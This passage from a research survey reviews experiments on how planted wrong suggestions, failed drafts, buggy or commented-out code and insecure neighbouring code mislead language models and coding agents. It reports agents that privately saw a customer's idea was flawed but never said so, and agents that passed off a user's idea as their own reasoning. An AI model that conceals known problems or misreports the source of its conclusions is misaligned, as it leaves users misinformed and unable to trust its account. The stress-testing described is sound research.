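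These losses are relative, so a model that solved 59 per cent of the problems without a suggestion would solve about 39 per cent in the third case. Every configuration lost accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce the loss, though it had helped when the prompt contained no suggestion.

Avena and colleagues suggest that arguments written by models persuade other models because they resemble correct answers in language and structure. However, the third form changed the answer as well as the argument. For each problem, it used the wrong answer of the best-performing model that had failed on it, and a strong model's wrong answer is likely to mislead other models even without an argument. A fourth condition, with the model's wrong answer but no justification, would have separated the two explanations. With only 20 problems, the difference between 11 and 7 per cent may also be due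 to chance.

One reason a bad argument might do more harm than a bad answer is that it seems to shape the model's reasoning, while a bare answer acts near the end. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tracked the probability of a planted wrong answer as the reasoning model R1-14B worked. In runs that ended with the planted answer, its probability typically reached one half about 35 per cent of the way through when the prompt contained false evidence, and 72 per cent of the way through when it contained only the wrong answer. But the experiment had no matched runs without misleading context, so the later rise may partly reflect when the model normally settles on an answer.

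### A draft that helped more than it hurt

In November 2026, a test of failed attempts gave a more favorable result. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, Huang and Liu (2026) took 198 math problems on which the small model Qwen3.5-4B had run out of space before giving an answer. They then asked it for the answer in a fresh session, showing it four candidate answers. Without its unfinished draft, the model got 92 problems right and 106 wrong. With the draft added, it got 118 right, because 39 of the wrong answers (37 per cent) were corrected and 13 of the right ones (14 per cent) became wrong. When a DeepSeek model received the same drafts, 32 answers changed from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong.

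This doesn't contradict the results on contextual drag, because the drafts were unfinished rather than known to be wrong. The model also had to reply with a single value in at most 32 tokens, so the draft was the only written reasoning it had. Raising the limit to 256 tokens didn't change accuracy, but the model was still told to give only the final value. An old draft helps a model less, and can hurt it more, when the model can reason at length.

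The end of the draft was the most useful part. Keeping roughly the last 580 tokens gave 116 correct answers, almost as many as the full draft, while keeping a similar amount from the beginning gave 96. The end may contain nearly complete results or the answer itself. It would also be the most dangerous part to keep when passing on a finished but wrong solution.

### Pulling a draft toward the model's own habits

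Tao and colleagues studied the opposite influence, that of a model on the draft. In July 2026 they reported experiments in which people and models first answered a question and then revised an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's. One task was to read a film review and guess the reviewer's rating of the film from 1 to 10.

All five models in the main experiment made their own ratings worse when they revised them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average squared error, for example, rose from 1.59 to 2.06. The models also mostly made each other's ratings worse. They usually improved people's ratings, but Tao and colleagues attribute this to people's first ratings being less accurate. By their account, models pull any draft toward their own usual answers, which helps only when those answers are better than the draft. People improved answers from nearly every source.

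This is compatible with anchoring. In the website example, the model answered seven days, which was halfway between the user's estimate and its own. The model revised the user's estimate, but the draft still influenced its answer.

The evidence that models drift toward their own habits is less direct than the evidence for the errors. Tao and colleagues found that revision made the text of explanations more like what the model wrote without seeing an earlier answer. They don't rule out other causes, including anchoring on the earlier text. The prompt also told the models to agree or disagree with another annotator, which may have encouraged needless changes. A neutral prompt reduced the damage to the film ratings but didn't eliminate it. Newer models' scores changed little on the math task, where GPT-5.2 went from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent after revising its own answers.

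### Whose mistakes the models saw

Machines wrote all the wrong drafts in *Contextual Drag*, the unfinished ones in Huang and Liu's test, and the most damaging justifications in the probability experiment. Tao and colleagues used answers from people, but each was a rating or a short answer with a sentence or two of explanation, not a full solution. The justifications that Avena and colleagues wrote come closest to a human worked solution, and they did the least harm. But their writers were probability experts imitating common fallacies, not students making honest mistakes.

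We therefore don't know whether a person's failed solution would lower a model's score by 10 or 30 points. Cheng and colleagues took their drafts from strong models to avoid measuring the effect of poor-quality text. A student's solution may contain cruder errors that are easier to spot. Unlike the anonymous drafts, it may also come with a request such as "can you finish this?", which gives the model a reason to keep the student's approach.

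A model asked to imitate students' mistakes may not produce realistic ones. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers give a model a student's wrong answer and ask for the reasoning behind it. The model often solves the problem correctly and then adds an unjustified step to reach the required answer. In one case it correctly arrived at 10, then subtracted something for no reason to get 4. A real student who answers 4 usually has a misunderstanding that leads there, and a test using the model's version would tell us little about whether a model can detect that misunderstanding.

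## Existing code that contains faults

Existing code constrains a model more than most drafts do. A model can replace a suggested price with another one, but a function it adds to a program has to fit the names, data formats and conventions already there. Programmers want this consistency, so a model that repeats a fault from the surrounding code can seem to be doing what the programmer asked, even though the programmer probably doesn't know about the fault.

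### One changed operator

An early experiment studied code completion, in which a model continues a program from where the programmer stopped. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models a task description and the opening lines of a solution. Some openings contained a potential bug, a small edit that breaks a completion that would otherwise have worked. The bug is "potential" because later lines may still make up for the edit.

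One of the tasks is a function that goes through a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the balance ever falls below zero. Here the first three lines are the draft and the last three are the natural completion:

```python
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op      # the sound version has += here
    if balance < 0:
        return True
return False
```

The function should return False after deposits of 1 and 2. The minus sign makes the balance drop to −1 after the first deposit, so the function returns True. A model could still make the program work by checking for `balance > 0`, since the changed line only reverses the sign of the balance. The model in the paper's example changed its completion, but the program failed.

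CodeGen-2B, a model with two billion parameters, solved 54.9 per cent of programming problems when the opening lines of code it was given were correct and 3.1 per cent when they contained one reversed operator. It solved 9.3 per cent with no opening lines. Dinh and colleagues also tested the model on mistakes made by people, which few experiments on drafts do. They took rejected entries to programming contests and paired each with the same person's later, accepted entry. CodeGen-2B solved 37.8 per cent of these problems with the accepted opening, 4.3 per cent with the rejected one and 8.6 per cent with neither.

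These falls are so steep partly because of how the test works. The model could not change the opening lines, and the researchers kept only edits that broke the original solution, so a model that wrote the usual continuation was almost bound to fail. CodeGen-2B mostly wrote that continuation, and in 90 per cent of the instances with failures its common completions didn't change in response to the bug. This is nearly the opposite of anchoring, because the draft's contents had too little influence on the model's output.

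Allowing repairs helped, at some cost to sound code:

| Method, with CodeGen-2B | Reversed operator | Same code, sound | Rejected entry | Accepted entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the code as it is | 3.1% | 54.9% | 4.3% | 37.8% |
| Repair the opening, then complete | 24.9% | 49.6% | 7.2% | 37.0% |
| Complete, then repair the program | 23.6% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| Delete the opening, then complete | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

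Repairing the opening first is worthwhile if more than about one draft in five contains a bug. The threshold for repairing the finished program is 57 per cent for reversed operators and 98 per cent for the contest entries. The tool that repaired finished programs was designed for errors such as wrong operators, which explains why it did much better on the artificial bugs than on people's real ones.

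Faulty code lowers the success rate of more recent models by less, at least when they are free to change it. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) had models adapt existing code to a new context in which parts of it no longer worked. GPT-4o succeeded in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 68.7 per cent when it wrote the code from scratch.

### Old bugs that come from memory

A model can also produce a bug that isn't in the draft. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 bugs that developers of open-source Java projects had fixed. They showed seven models only the code before the faulty line, and compared the line each model wrote next with the old bug and its fix. In one case, the program needed one iterator for the path `p1` and another for `p2`, but the original programmer had used `p1` for both, and GPT-3.5 did the same.

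GPT-4o's completions exactly matched the fixed line 151 times and the buggy line 152 times. Guo and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical one, but the counts in their results add up to 415 out of 1,043, or 40 per cent. Both percentages exclude lines that resembled neither version, so they don't cover all the models' errors. Such lines made up between 26 and 61 per cent of completions, depending on the model.

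Guo and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized the bugs from training data, which probably included the faulty versions of these public projects. Some matches may have a simpler cause, since anyone who copies the line for `p1` can forget to change it to `p2`. In either case, the code before the gap was sound, so cleaning up the draft would not have prevented the error. An experimenter who plants a known bug from a public project can therefore mistake memorization for the influence of the draft, unless they also run a control without the bug.

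### Tests that certify a bug

A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. When a model writes tests for existing code, it often has to infer the right result from that same code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how often this leads to tests that accept a bug's output as correct.

The researchers used 318 methods (named blocks of code) from 17 Java projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, wrote tests from one version or the other. Two of the models did this both with and without reasoning, making 13 configurations. The researchers ran every test on both versions. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and effective if it does the reverse.

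One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, should treat two texts as equal if they contain the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returned false for a `String` and a `StringBuilder` with the same contents. A misguided test for it needs only two lines:

```java
CharSequence other = new StringBuilder("abc");
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", other));
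```

This test passes until someone fixes the method, and then it fails. Replacing `assertFalse` with `assertTrue` would turn it into an effective test.

When models wrote tests from buggy code, 3.84 per cent of the tests were misguided, meaning that they passed on the buggy code and failed on the fixed code, and 2.98 per cent were effective, meaning the reverse. When models wrote tests from fixed code, 0.46 per cent were misguided and 8.51 per cent were effective. The percentages are small because most tests don't exercise the bug. Among the tests that gave different results on the two versions, 57 per cent of those written from buggy code were misguided, compared with 5 per cent of those written from fixed code.

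The fixed code shows the model the right behavior, so it is not a neutral control. A fairer baseline is a prompt that gives the method's name and surroundings but not its body. With that prompt, 1.62 per cent of tests were misguided and 2.52 per cent were effective. Including the buggy code more than doubled the share of misguided tests. It didn't lower the share of effective tests, but it concentrated them in fewer methods. On average, the models caught the bug in 45 of the 318 methods with the buggy code and in 55 without it.

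Models that wrote many effective tests from fixed code also wrote many misguided ones from buggy code (r = 0.90). Part of this correlation arises because some models write more tests, but it is still 0.72 when calculated from percentages instead of counts. More capable models were less influenced by irrelevant numbers, but here a model that is better at working out what code does is also better at describing its bugs as intended behavior.

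Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to have the model first write a docstring, a short description of what the method is for, and then write the tests from the docstring without seeing the code. In a stronger version, the model looks for mistakes in the code before it writes the docstring.

| What the model works from | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
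| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |

Adding a description or an instruction made little difference while the code stayed in view, but removing the code helped, much as deleting or filtering a failed solution helped with math problems. Part of the benefit comes from the question itself, because a model asked for a method's purpose often describes what the method should do. Zhao and colleagues checked the stronger version's descriptions by hand. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 318 descriptions, 198 gave the correct behavior and 48 preserved the bug. Half of those 48 led to misguided tests, compared with 7 per cent of the rest.

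The remedy can increase false alarms (tests that fail on correct code). On the fixed versions, the average share of false alarms rose only slightly, from 37.5 to 39.0 per cent, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 30.6 to 38.7 per cent. A short description may also leave out details that matter in code with many dependencies.

A misguided test, which treats faulty behaviour as correct, can stay in a project for a long time. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) injected faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, using only faults that the project's own tests missed. Between 8 and 17 per cent of the tests that a model then wrote were misguided, and 2.4 to 4.8 per cent revealed the fault.

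In practice, developers would probably never see the tests that revealed the fault. Tools that generate tests usually accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and a test that reveals a fault fails on it. The tool then rewrites or discards that test, which leaves only tests that miss the fault or certify it. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the certifying tests through later changes to the projects, and 83 to 91 per cent still certified the fault at the end. When a developer fixes such a fault, the test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

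### Weaknesses copied from elsewhere in a project

In the experiments so far, the fault was in the code that the model had to continue or test. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked whether a weakness elsewhere in a project also spreads. They tested coding agents, which are models that can search a project's files, edit them and run programs on their own.

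The researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project at the site of a known vulnerability (a fault that an attacker can exploit). The agent had to write the missing piece from a short description. The task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the vulnerability.

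One task comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to build a file path by adding a two-byte identifier to the path of the parent folder, which is unsafe unless the code first checks that the result will fit. Another file, which does the same job for a different card, had this check in one version of the task but not in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions and included the check only in the version where the file had it.

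Five models each attempted 20 such pairs of tasks, with five runs per version. On average, the share of secure implementations was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91 to 42 per cent. The models' memory of the original projects can't explain this difference, because it would have affected both versions of a task equally.

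The 35-point difference combines the harm from a bad example with the help from a good one, just as a comparison between a high and a low anchor combines the effects of both. The test has no neutral version because the agent needs the rest of the project to do the task. The figure also applies only to code with a close counterpart elsewhere in the project. Of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, 804 had a fix within a single function, and 253 of those had sufficiently similar code in the same project. Sun and colleagues reviewed about 50 of these by hand to find their 20.

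A second experiment does have a neutral baseline. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 wrote new web services for 96 tasks, either in an otherwise empty project or in one with up to five finished services that they didn't need. Compared with the empty project, insecure existing services lowered the share of new services that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, secure services added 9 points and insecure ones took away about 3.5, so most of its sensitivity to existing code was useful. The effects were probably smaller than in the C and C++ projects because the agents could do the task without reading the existing services.

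The agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than just work less carefully in a carelessly written project. If they were only less careful, any insecure neighbor would probably make their code worse, but neighbors whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new service had only small and inconsistent effects.

Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, and the agents identified the vulnerability in 70 per cent of cases. We don't know how often the same question would have raised false alarms about secure code, so the result doesn't show how well a routine review would work. But it is consistent with the result for failed math solutions, where GPT-OSS-20B lost accuracy even when it had judged the draft wrong.

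Each copied vulnerability gives later agents another example to follow. In the web-service tasks, five insecure neighbors did more harm than one, so the problem could grow over time. But Sun and colleagues tested only single contributions, and real projects also fix vulnerabilities.

### Telling a model to ignore bad code

Sun and colleagues repeated the C and C++ tasks with extra instructions. Telling the agents to "follow the same structure and code style" widened the gap between secure and insecure projects to 39–55 points. Two other instructions narrowed it to 11–32 points. One was the warning "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." The other only asked the agents to follow best practices for security, without mentioning existing code.

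In the web-service tasks, the warning was less useful. Compared with the instruction to follow the existing style, it reduced the harm from insecure neighboring code for all three agents, but it also reduced the benefit from secure code. Compared with no instruction, it brought Opus 5 back to its baseline and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the warning's effect was to make the models rely less on any neighboring code, good or bad. Shapira and colleagues found the same effect with factual questions, where prompts against agreeing with the user also made models less responsive to credible sources.

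Asking for secure code seems to work better than asking the model to distrust the existing code. In the C and C++ tasks, it improved the results in both secure and insecure projects. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 91 to 100 per cent in the secure projects and from 42 to 68 per cent in the insecure ones, where about a third of its implementations were still vulnerable.

Faulty code can affect a coding assistant's output even after the programmer has rejected it. Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which stays in the file but never runs. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put defective commented-out code near a gap that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot or Cursor had to fill. Copilot with GPT-4o produced the original defect in 394 of 1,000 files without the comment, and in 567 when the comment was one line below the gap. Harmless commented-out code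 did not have the same effect.

Huang and colleagues then added the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code." The number of defects fell by at most 22 per cent in any combination of assistant and model. A reduction of that size would still leave Copilot with GPT-4o at about 443 defects, compared with 394 without the commented-out code. Marking the code as vulnerable made little difference overall, and defects still increased when the researchers deleted the second half of the commented-out code. Deference to the programmer poorly explains these results, since the programmer had disabled the code. An assistant might still take the commented-out code as a sign of what belongs in the gap, but not after being told to ignore it.

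### When to match existing code

Matching existing code is often right. Correct opening lines raised CodeGen-2B's success rate from 9 to 55 per cent, and secure neighboring code made agents' web services safer. How closely a model should follow the code depends on what the code is evidence for. A program in daily use is good evidence about names, data formats and the way its parts fit together, because a mistake in these usually shows up at once. It is much weaker evidence about security, since a missing length check may cause no trouble until someone sends an unusually long input.

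An agent could therefore copy a project's style and still work out the safety checks for itself. The instruction to follow the project's structure and style didn't require more than this, but it made the agents copy more vulnerabilities, so they apparently didn't separate style from safety checks.

Whether a model's tests should copy the behavior of existing code depends on what the programmer wants them for. Regression tests record what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. If the code is sound, these tests should copy its behavior. In a companion paper, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), the same three researchers found that coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, can help to compare models that write regression tests for sound code. Coverage is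 not a reliable guide when the code may already contain the bug that the tests should find.

A programmer about to reorganize old code might want a test that records a known bug, to make sure that nothing changes by accident. The two-line test of `StringUtils.equals` would then be correct, as long as its name made clear that it recorded current rather than intended behavior. A bare request to write unit tests doesn't specify which kind of test the programmer wants.

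Dinh and colleagues argue that a coding tool should treat unfinished code as a hint of what the programmer intends, and suggest a change where the code seems to work against that intention. The same approach would suit an agent in a finished project. It could write the new code safely and mention the unsafe code it found elsewhere, so that the programmer can decide what to do about it. If it copied the unsafe pattern for consistency, it could at least say so, but the agents that Sun and colleagues tested seldom gave such a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the vulnerability in its final message for 11.8 per cent of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

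## A wrong diagnosis given to an agent

Like the coding agents in the last section, agents that serve customers or search the web act through tools over many steps and see the result of each step before choosing the next. An agent can therefore test a user's diagnosis before acting on it, which a model answering a quiz question can't do. So a wrong diagnosis should do less harm than a wrong answer.

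Django, a toolkit for building websites, had a bug in its rule for valid usernames. The rule accepted names that ended in a line break, because the symbol for "end of text" in its pattern also matches just before a final line break. An agent might receive a report of this bug with the wrong diagnosis that the rule works as designed and the login forms aren't cleaning what people type. Stripping line breaks in the forms would hide the problem there, but the rule would still accept bad names everywhere else. The agent could discover that the diagnosis is wrong in one step by running the rule on a name that ends in a line break.

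*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents this diagnosis and thousands of other wrong suggestions. The agents could check the suggestions, but that didn't protect them much. The suggestions lowered scores in 29 of 30 combinations of model and task set.

### How XYEval adds bad advice

The name refers to the XY problem, in which a person asks about an attempted solution (X) instead of the real problem (Y). Wu and colleagues give the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the real problem is a rattling engine. The name fits their experiment only loosely, because their prompts always include the full task, so the agent is given the real problem too.

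The researchers, at Google DeepMind, started from six existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and another model plays the customer. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro consist mostly of real bugs to fix. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. MCP-Atlas has questions that require several online tools. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level academic questions, which the models answer in a single response without tools.

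For five of the six, a model saw the task and its correct solution, then wrote a plausible suggestion that would lead to failure. The suggestion had to start with "I think" and sound confident. For τ²-bench, the researchers wrote six false beliefs themselves, such as a customer's memory that upgrading to business class will solve the problem. The suggestions are not orders, and the original tests still decide whether the agent succeeded, so an agent would lose nothing by ignoring them.

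Wu and colleagues measure the harm as a relative drop:

(score with the suggestion − score without it) / score without it

On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60 of 89 tasks without suggestions and 32 with them, which gives (32 − 60) / 60, or −47 per cent. That was the largest drop. The table shows all the scores in per cent, without and with the suggestion:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
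|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 | 85.6 → 53.8 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 53.8 → 37.2 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 | 46.8 → 41.5 | 43.6 → 38.5 | 51.8 → 48.5 |
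| MCP-Atlas | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 | 79.6 → 58.8 | 83.0 → 68.1 | 66.9 → 55.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 generally resisted wrong diagnoses best, but on SWE-bench Verified its performance fell more than that of any Gemini model. Comparisons between models are less reliable on Terminal-Bench, because each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT received suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may well be more easily misled by its own wrong suggestions.

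### Bad luck and missing hints

The agent would have failed some of the lost tasks anyway. If it solves a task in 60 per cent of its runs, it has a 24 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.4) of succeeding in one run and failing in the next, and the same chance of failing first and then succeeding.

Wu and colleagues also calculate the drop only for tasks that the agent solved without the suggestion, and argue that this isolates the effect of the advice. This removes tasks beyond the agent's ability, but it keeps tasks that the agent solved by luck and leaves out those it failed by bad luck. With the suggestion, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 25 per cent of the Humanity's Last Exam questions it had answered correctly without it, but its overall score fell by only 9 per cent, because it also correctly answered some questions it had missed before.

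Five of the results come from samples of 200 tasks, so we can work out the counts behind the percentages:

| Model and benchmark | Solved without the suggestion | Lost with it | Newly solved with it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Verified | 180 | 32 | 3 | −29 |
| GPT 5.5, SWE-bench Verified | 161 | 46 | 13 | −33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 142 | 31 | 8 | −23 |
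| GPT 5.5, SWE-bench Pro | 115 | 22 | 3 | −19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, SWE-bench Pro | 123 | 8 | 11 | +3 |

Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the net change is the fairer measure of the advice's effect. Claude and GPT had large net losses. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the only net gain in the experiment, but this becomes a drop of 6.5 per cent if we count only the tasks it had solved before. Both Gemini figures are compatible with the advice having no effect.

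Other experiments indicate how much agents' results vary by chance. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, repeated identical runs on 300 bugs from a related benchmark, and two runs disagreed on 12 to 73 of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The drops of 14.5 and 16.5 points for Claude and GPT are well beyond that range. The Gemini models' drops of 7 to 8 points are closer to it, though all three models' scores fell.

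In SWE-bench Verified, 298 of the 500 bug reports contain the user's own ideas about the cause. The control prompt kept these hints, but the main test replaced them with the bad suggestion. An agent could therefore score lower on the main test because it had lost a good hint, even if it ignored the bad one.

Wu and colleagues checked this with two of the Gemini models by adding the bad suggestion to the full original report. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.8 per cent with or without the original hints. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 72.4 per cent with them and 70.8 without, so the missing hints may explain about 1.6 points of its 7.2-point drop, and the bad suggestion seems to account for the rest. Nobody ran this check with Claude or GPT, whose drops on this benchmark were about twice as large.

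### Agents ordered to follow the bad advice

In another test on SWE-bench Verified, the system prompt told the agents that the user's suggestions were correct and must be followed exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash 60.6 per cent.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agents running tests, seeing that the suggested fix had failed and correcting it. In the Django example, an agent that followed the suggestion could clean the input in the login forms, notice that the rule still accepts a bad name, and repair the rule too. The unnecessary change to the forms would do no harm. Some of the suggestions may also have been too weak to cause a failure. The model that wrote them was told to make its best attempt if it couldn't find one that would break the tests, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

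The order to obey also gives a rough measure of how far the agents followed the advice when they had a choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 27.0 points when it had to obey and 8.4 points, or 31 per cent as much, when it didn't. The share was 41 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so these agents did reject much of the bad advice.

### Customers who insist

The simulated customers in τ²-bench normally drop their idea as soon as the agent advises against it. In a harder version, they dropped it only after the agent had fully explained why it wouldn't help. With these more insistent customers, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed two more of the 50 airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash failed one more, and Gemini 3.7 Flash failed no more than before. These differences are small, though *XYEval* presents them as a substantial further weakness. Most of the drop in performance had already occurred with the customers who gave way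 easily.

Telling the agent to expect such customers and defend its own reasoning helped much more than insistence hurt. It cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop on the airline tasks from 53 to 16 per cent, and on the shop's tasks from 26 to 4 per cent. However, the instruction included specific warnings against "invalid cancellations" and "unnecessary human transfers". Two of the six planted ideas were cancelling and asking for a human agent, so part of the improvement may come from having given the agents the answer.

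It is also debatable whether the agent was always wrong to comply. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change the T-shirts in an order to purple, then said that cancelling the order would solve everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed the refund of $2,772.44 with the customer and cancelled the order. This counts as a failure on the benchmark because the customer's real goal was purple T-shirts. But customers are allowed to cancel their own orders, and this one agreed twice. A good shop assistant would have asked whether the customer still wanted the shirts and, if not, cancelled the order.

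### A general warning and a specific one

Wu and colleagues tried two warnings in the system prompt. The general one described the XY problem and told the agent to evaluate all user suggestions critically. The specific one quoted the planted suggestion and called it a deliberate distraction. The scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro were:

| Benchmark | No suggestion | Suggestion | With general warning | With specific warning |
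|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 88.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% | 88.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 67.4% | 36.0% | 55.1% | 65.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46.8% | 41.5% | 48.8% | 52.3% |

The general warning recovered more than half of the loss on Terminal-Bench but none of it on SWE-bench Verified. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it removed the whole loss on Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, but the model still lost 7 per cent on τ²-bench. The warning probably failed on SWE-bench because the agent can't judge a diagnosis until it has more or less found the bug, and being suspicious doesn't help it find the bug.

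The specific warning restored nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance, which is strong evidence that the suggestions caused the drops. The warning is much less useful as a remedy, since anyone who knows that a suggestion is wrong can delete it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model did better with a suggestion marked as wrong than with no suggestion, because it had one fewer line of thought to try. By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing on the AIME 2024 problems from having a full worked solution labeled as wrong, but a full solution gives a model much more to copy than a suggestion of one or two sentences.

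All of these suggestions were bad, so we can't tell whether the general warning improved the agents' judgment or would also make them reject good advice. Prompts against agreeing with the user had a similar side effect on Shapira and colleagues' models.

### Early acceptance and silent doubts

Wu and colleagues had a judge model read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and mark where an agent disagreed with the user or accepted the false suggestion. Agents accepted the suggestion almost only in runs that failed, and disagreed mostly in runs that succeeded. As with the failed math solutions, agents that understood the task better may have been more likely both to disagree and to succeed.

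When agents accepted a suggestion, they usually treated it as fact without examining it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 54 per cent of its acceptances, Claude Opus 4.8 in 67 per cent and GPT 5.5 in 89 per cent. One agent wrote that the description "correctly points out" the cause and proceeded on that basis. Agents openly deferred to the user's authority much less often, in 2 to 10 per cent of acceptances. Claude expressed doubts but complied anyway in 19 per cent of its acceptances. These figures are based on what the agents wrote, which may leave out part of what influenced them.

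In failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, the agents typically accepted the wrong diagnosis early. It didn't make runs longer on average, so they don't seem to have spent extra steps checking it. In successful runs, they either spotted the flaw at once or came to disagree as they saw their test results.

An early mistake can be hard to undo because it determines what the agent looks at next. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) describes a bug report about ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The report emphasized how the servers vote, which led the agent to the voting code, but the fault was in a more general part of the code. The agent's keyword searches no longer turned up the right file, and it arrived at a coherent but wrong diagnosis. Agents recovered late in only 26 of the 124 runs in which they had inspected at least two source files.

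Agents also sometimes described the user's idea as their own. Given the Django suggestion, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem", although the idea came from the prompt. An agent can come up with the same wrong idea by itself, so Wu and colleagues compared runs with and without the suggestion. Agents claimed the idea in the first person more than twice as often when the prompt contained it. A user who reads such a record might mistake the agent's "gut feeling" for independent support of the user's own guess.

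The opposite problem occurred in τ²-bench, where agents often noticed the flaw but didn't mention it to the customer. In about 92 per cent of conversations, the agent recognized in its private reasoning that the customer's idea was flawed or broke a rule. The agent never told the customer in 23 per cent of those conversations for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 34 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Insistent customers heard about the problem more often, probably because they kept asking. An agent that said nothing may still have ignored the idea and solved the real problem, but the customer would go on believing that a business-class upgrade solves the problem and might pay for one next time.

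### Three responses to a false diagnosis

An earlier test, *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), examined an agent's next decision instead of its final result. To avoid bugs that were too hard, the researchers chose ones from SWE-bench Verified that at least three of five models had solved. A model then wrote a professional-sounding but false diagnosis of two or three sentences, which the researchers added to the bug report. They ran an agent on the task and stopped it when it had gathered all the relevant information and was ready to act. Each tested model received the record of the run up to that point and produced only the next thought and action.

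A judge model sorted the responses into three groups:

- **Misled.** One bug report concerned a type of data called a memoryview. The record already showed that an existing Django function could handle it, but the model repeated the false diagnosis and added a redundant fix.
- **Partly influenced.** In a bug in Pylint, a program that checks code, the model didn't repeat the diagnosis but went to inspect the function that it blamed, without questioning the claim.
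- **Resistant.** In the astronomy library Astropy, the model read the code that the diagnosis blamed, saw that it did nothing wrong, and moved on to a better suspect.

The false diagnosis misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 35 per cent and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 49 per cent. The published average scores imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted in about 41 per cent of cases and was partly influenced in about 38 per cent. The partly influenced cases are hard to interpret, because inspecting the function that a user blames is also the sensible first step in checking the claim. We can't tell from a single frozen step whether the model would have rejected the diagnosis after reading the code.

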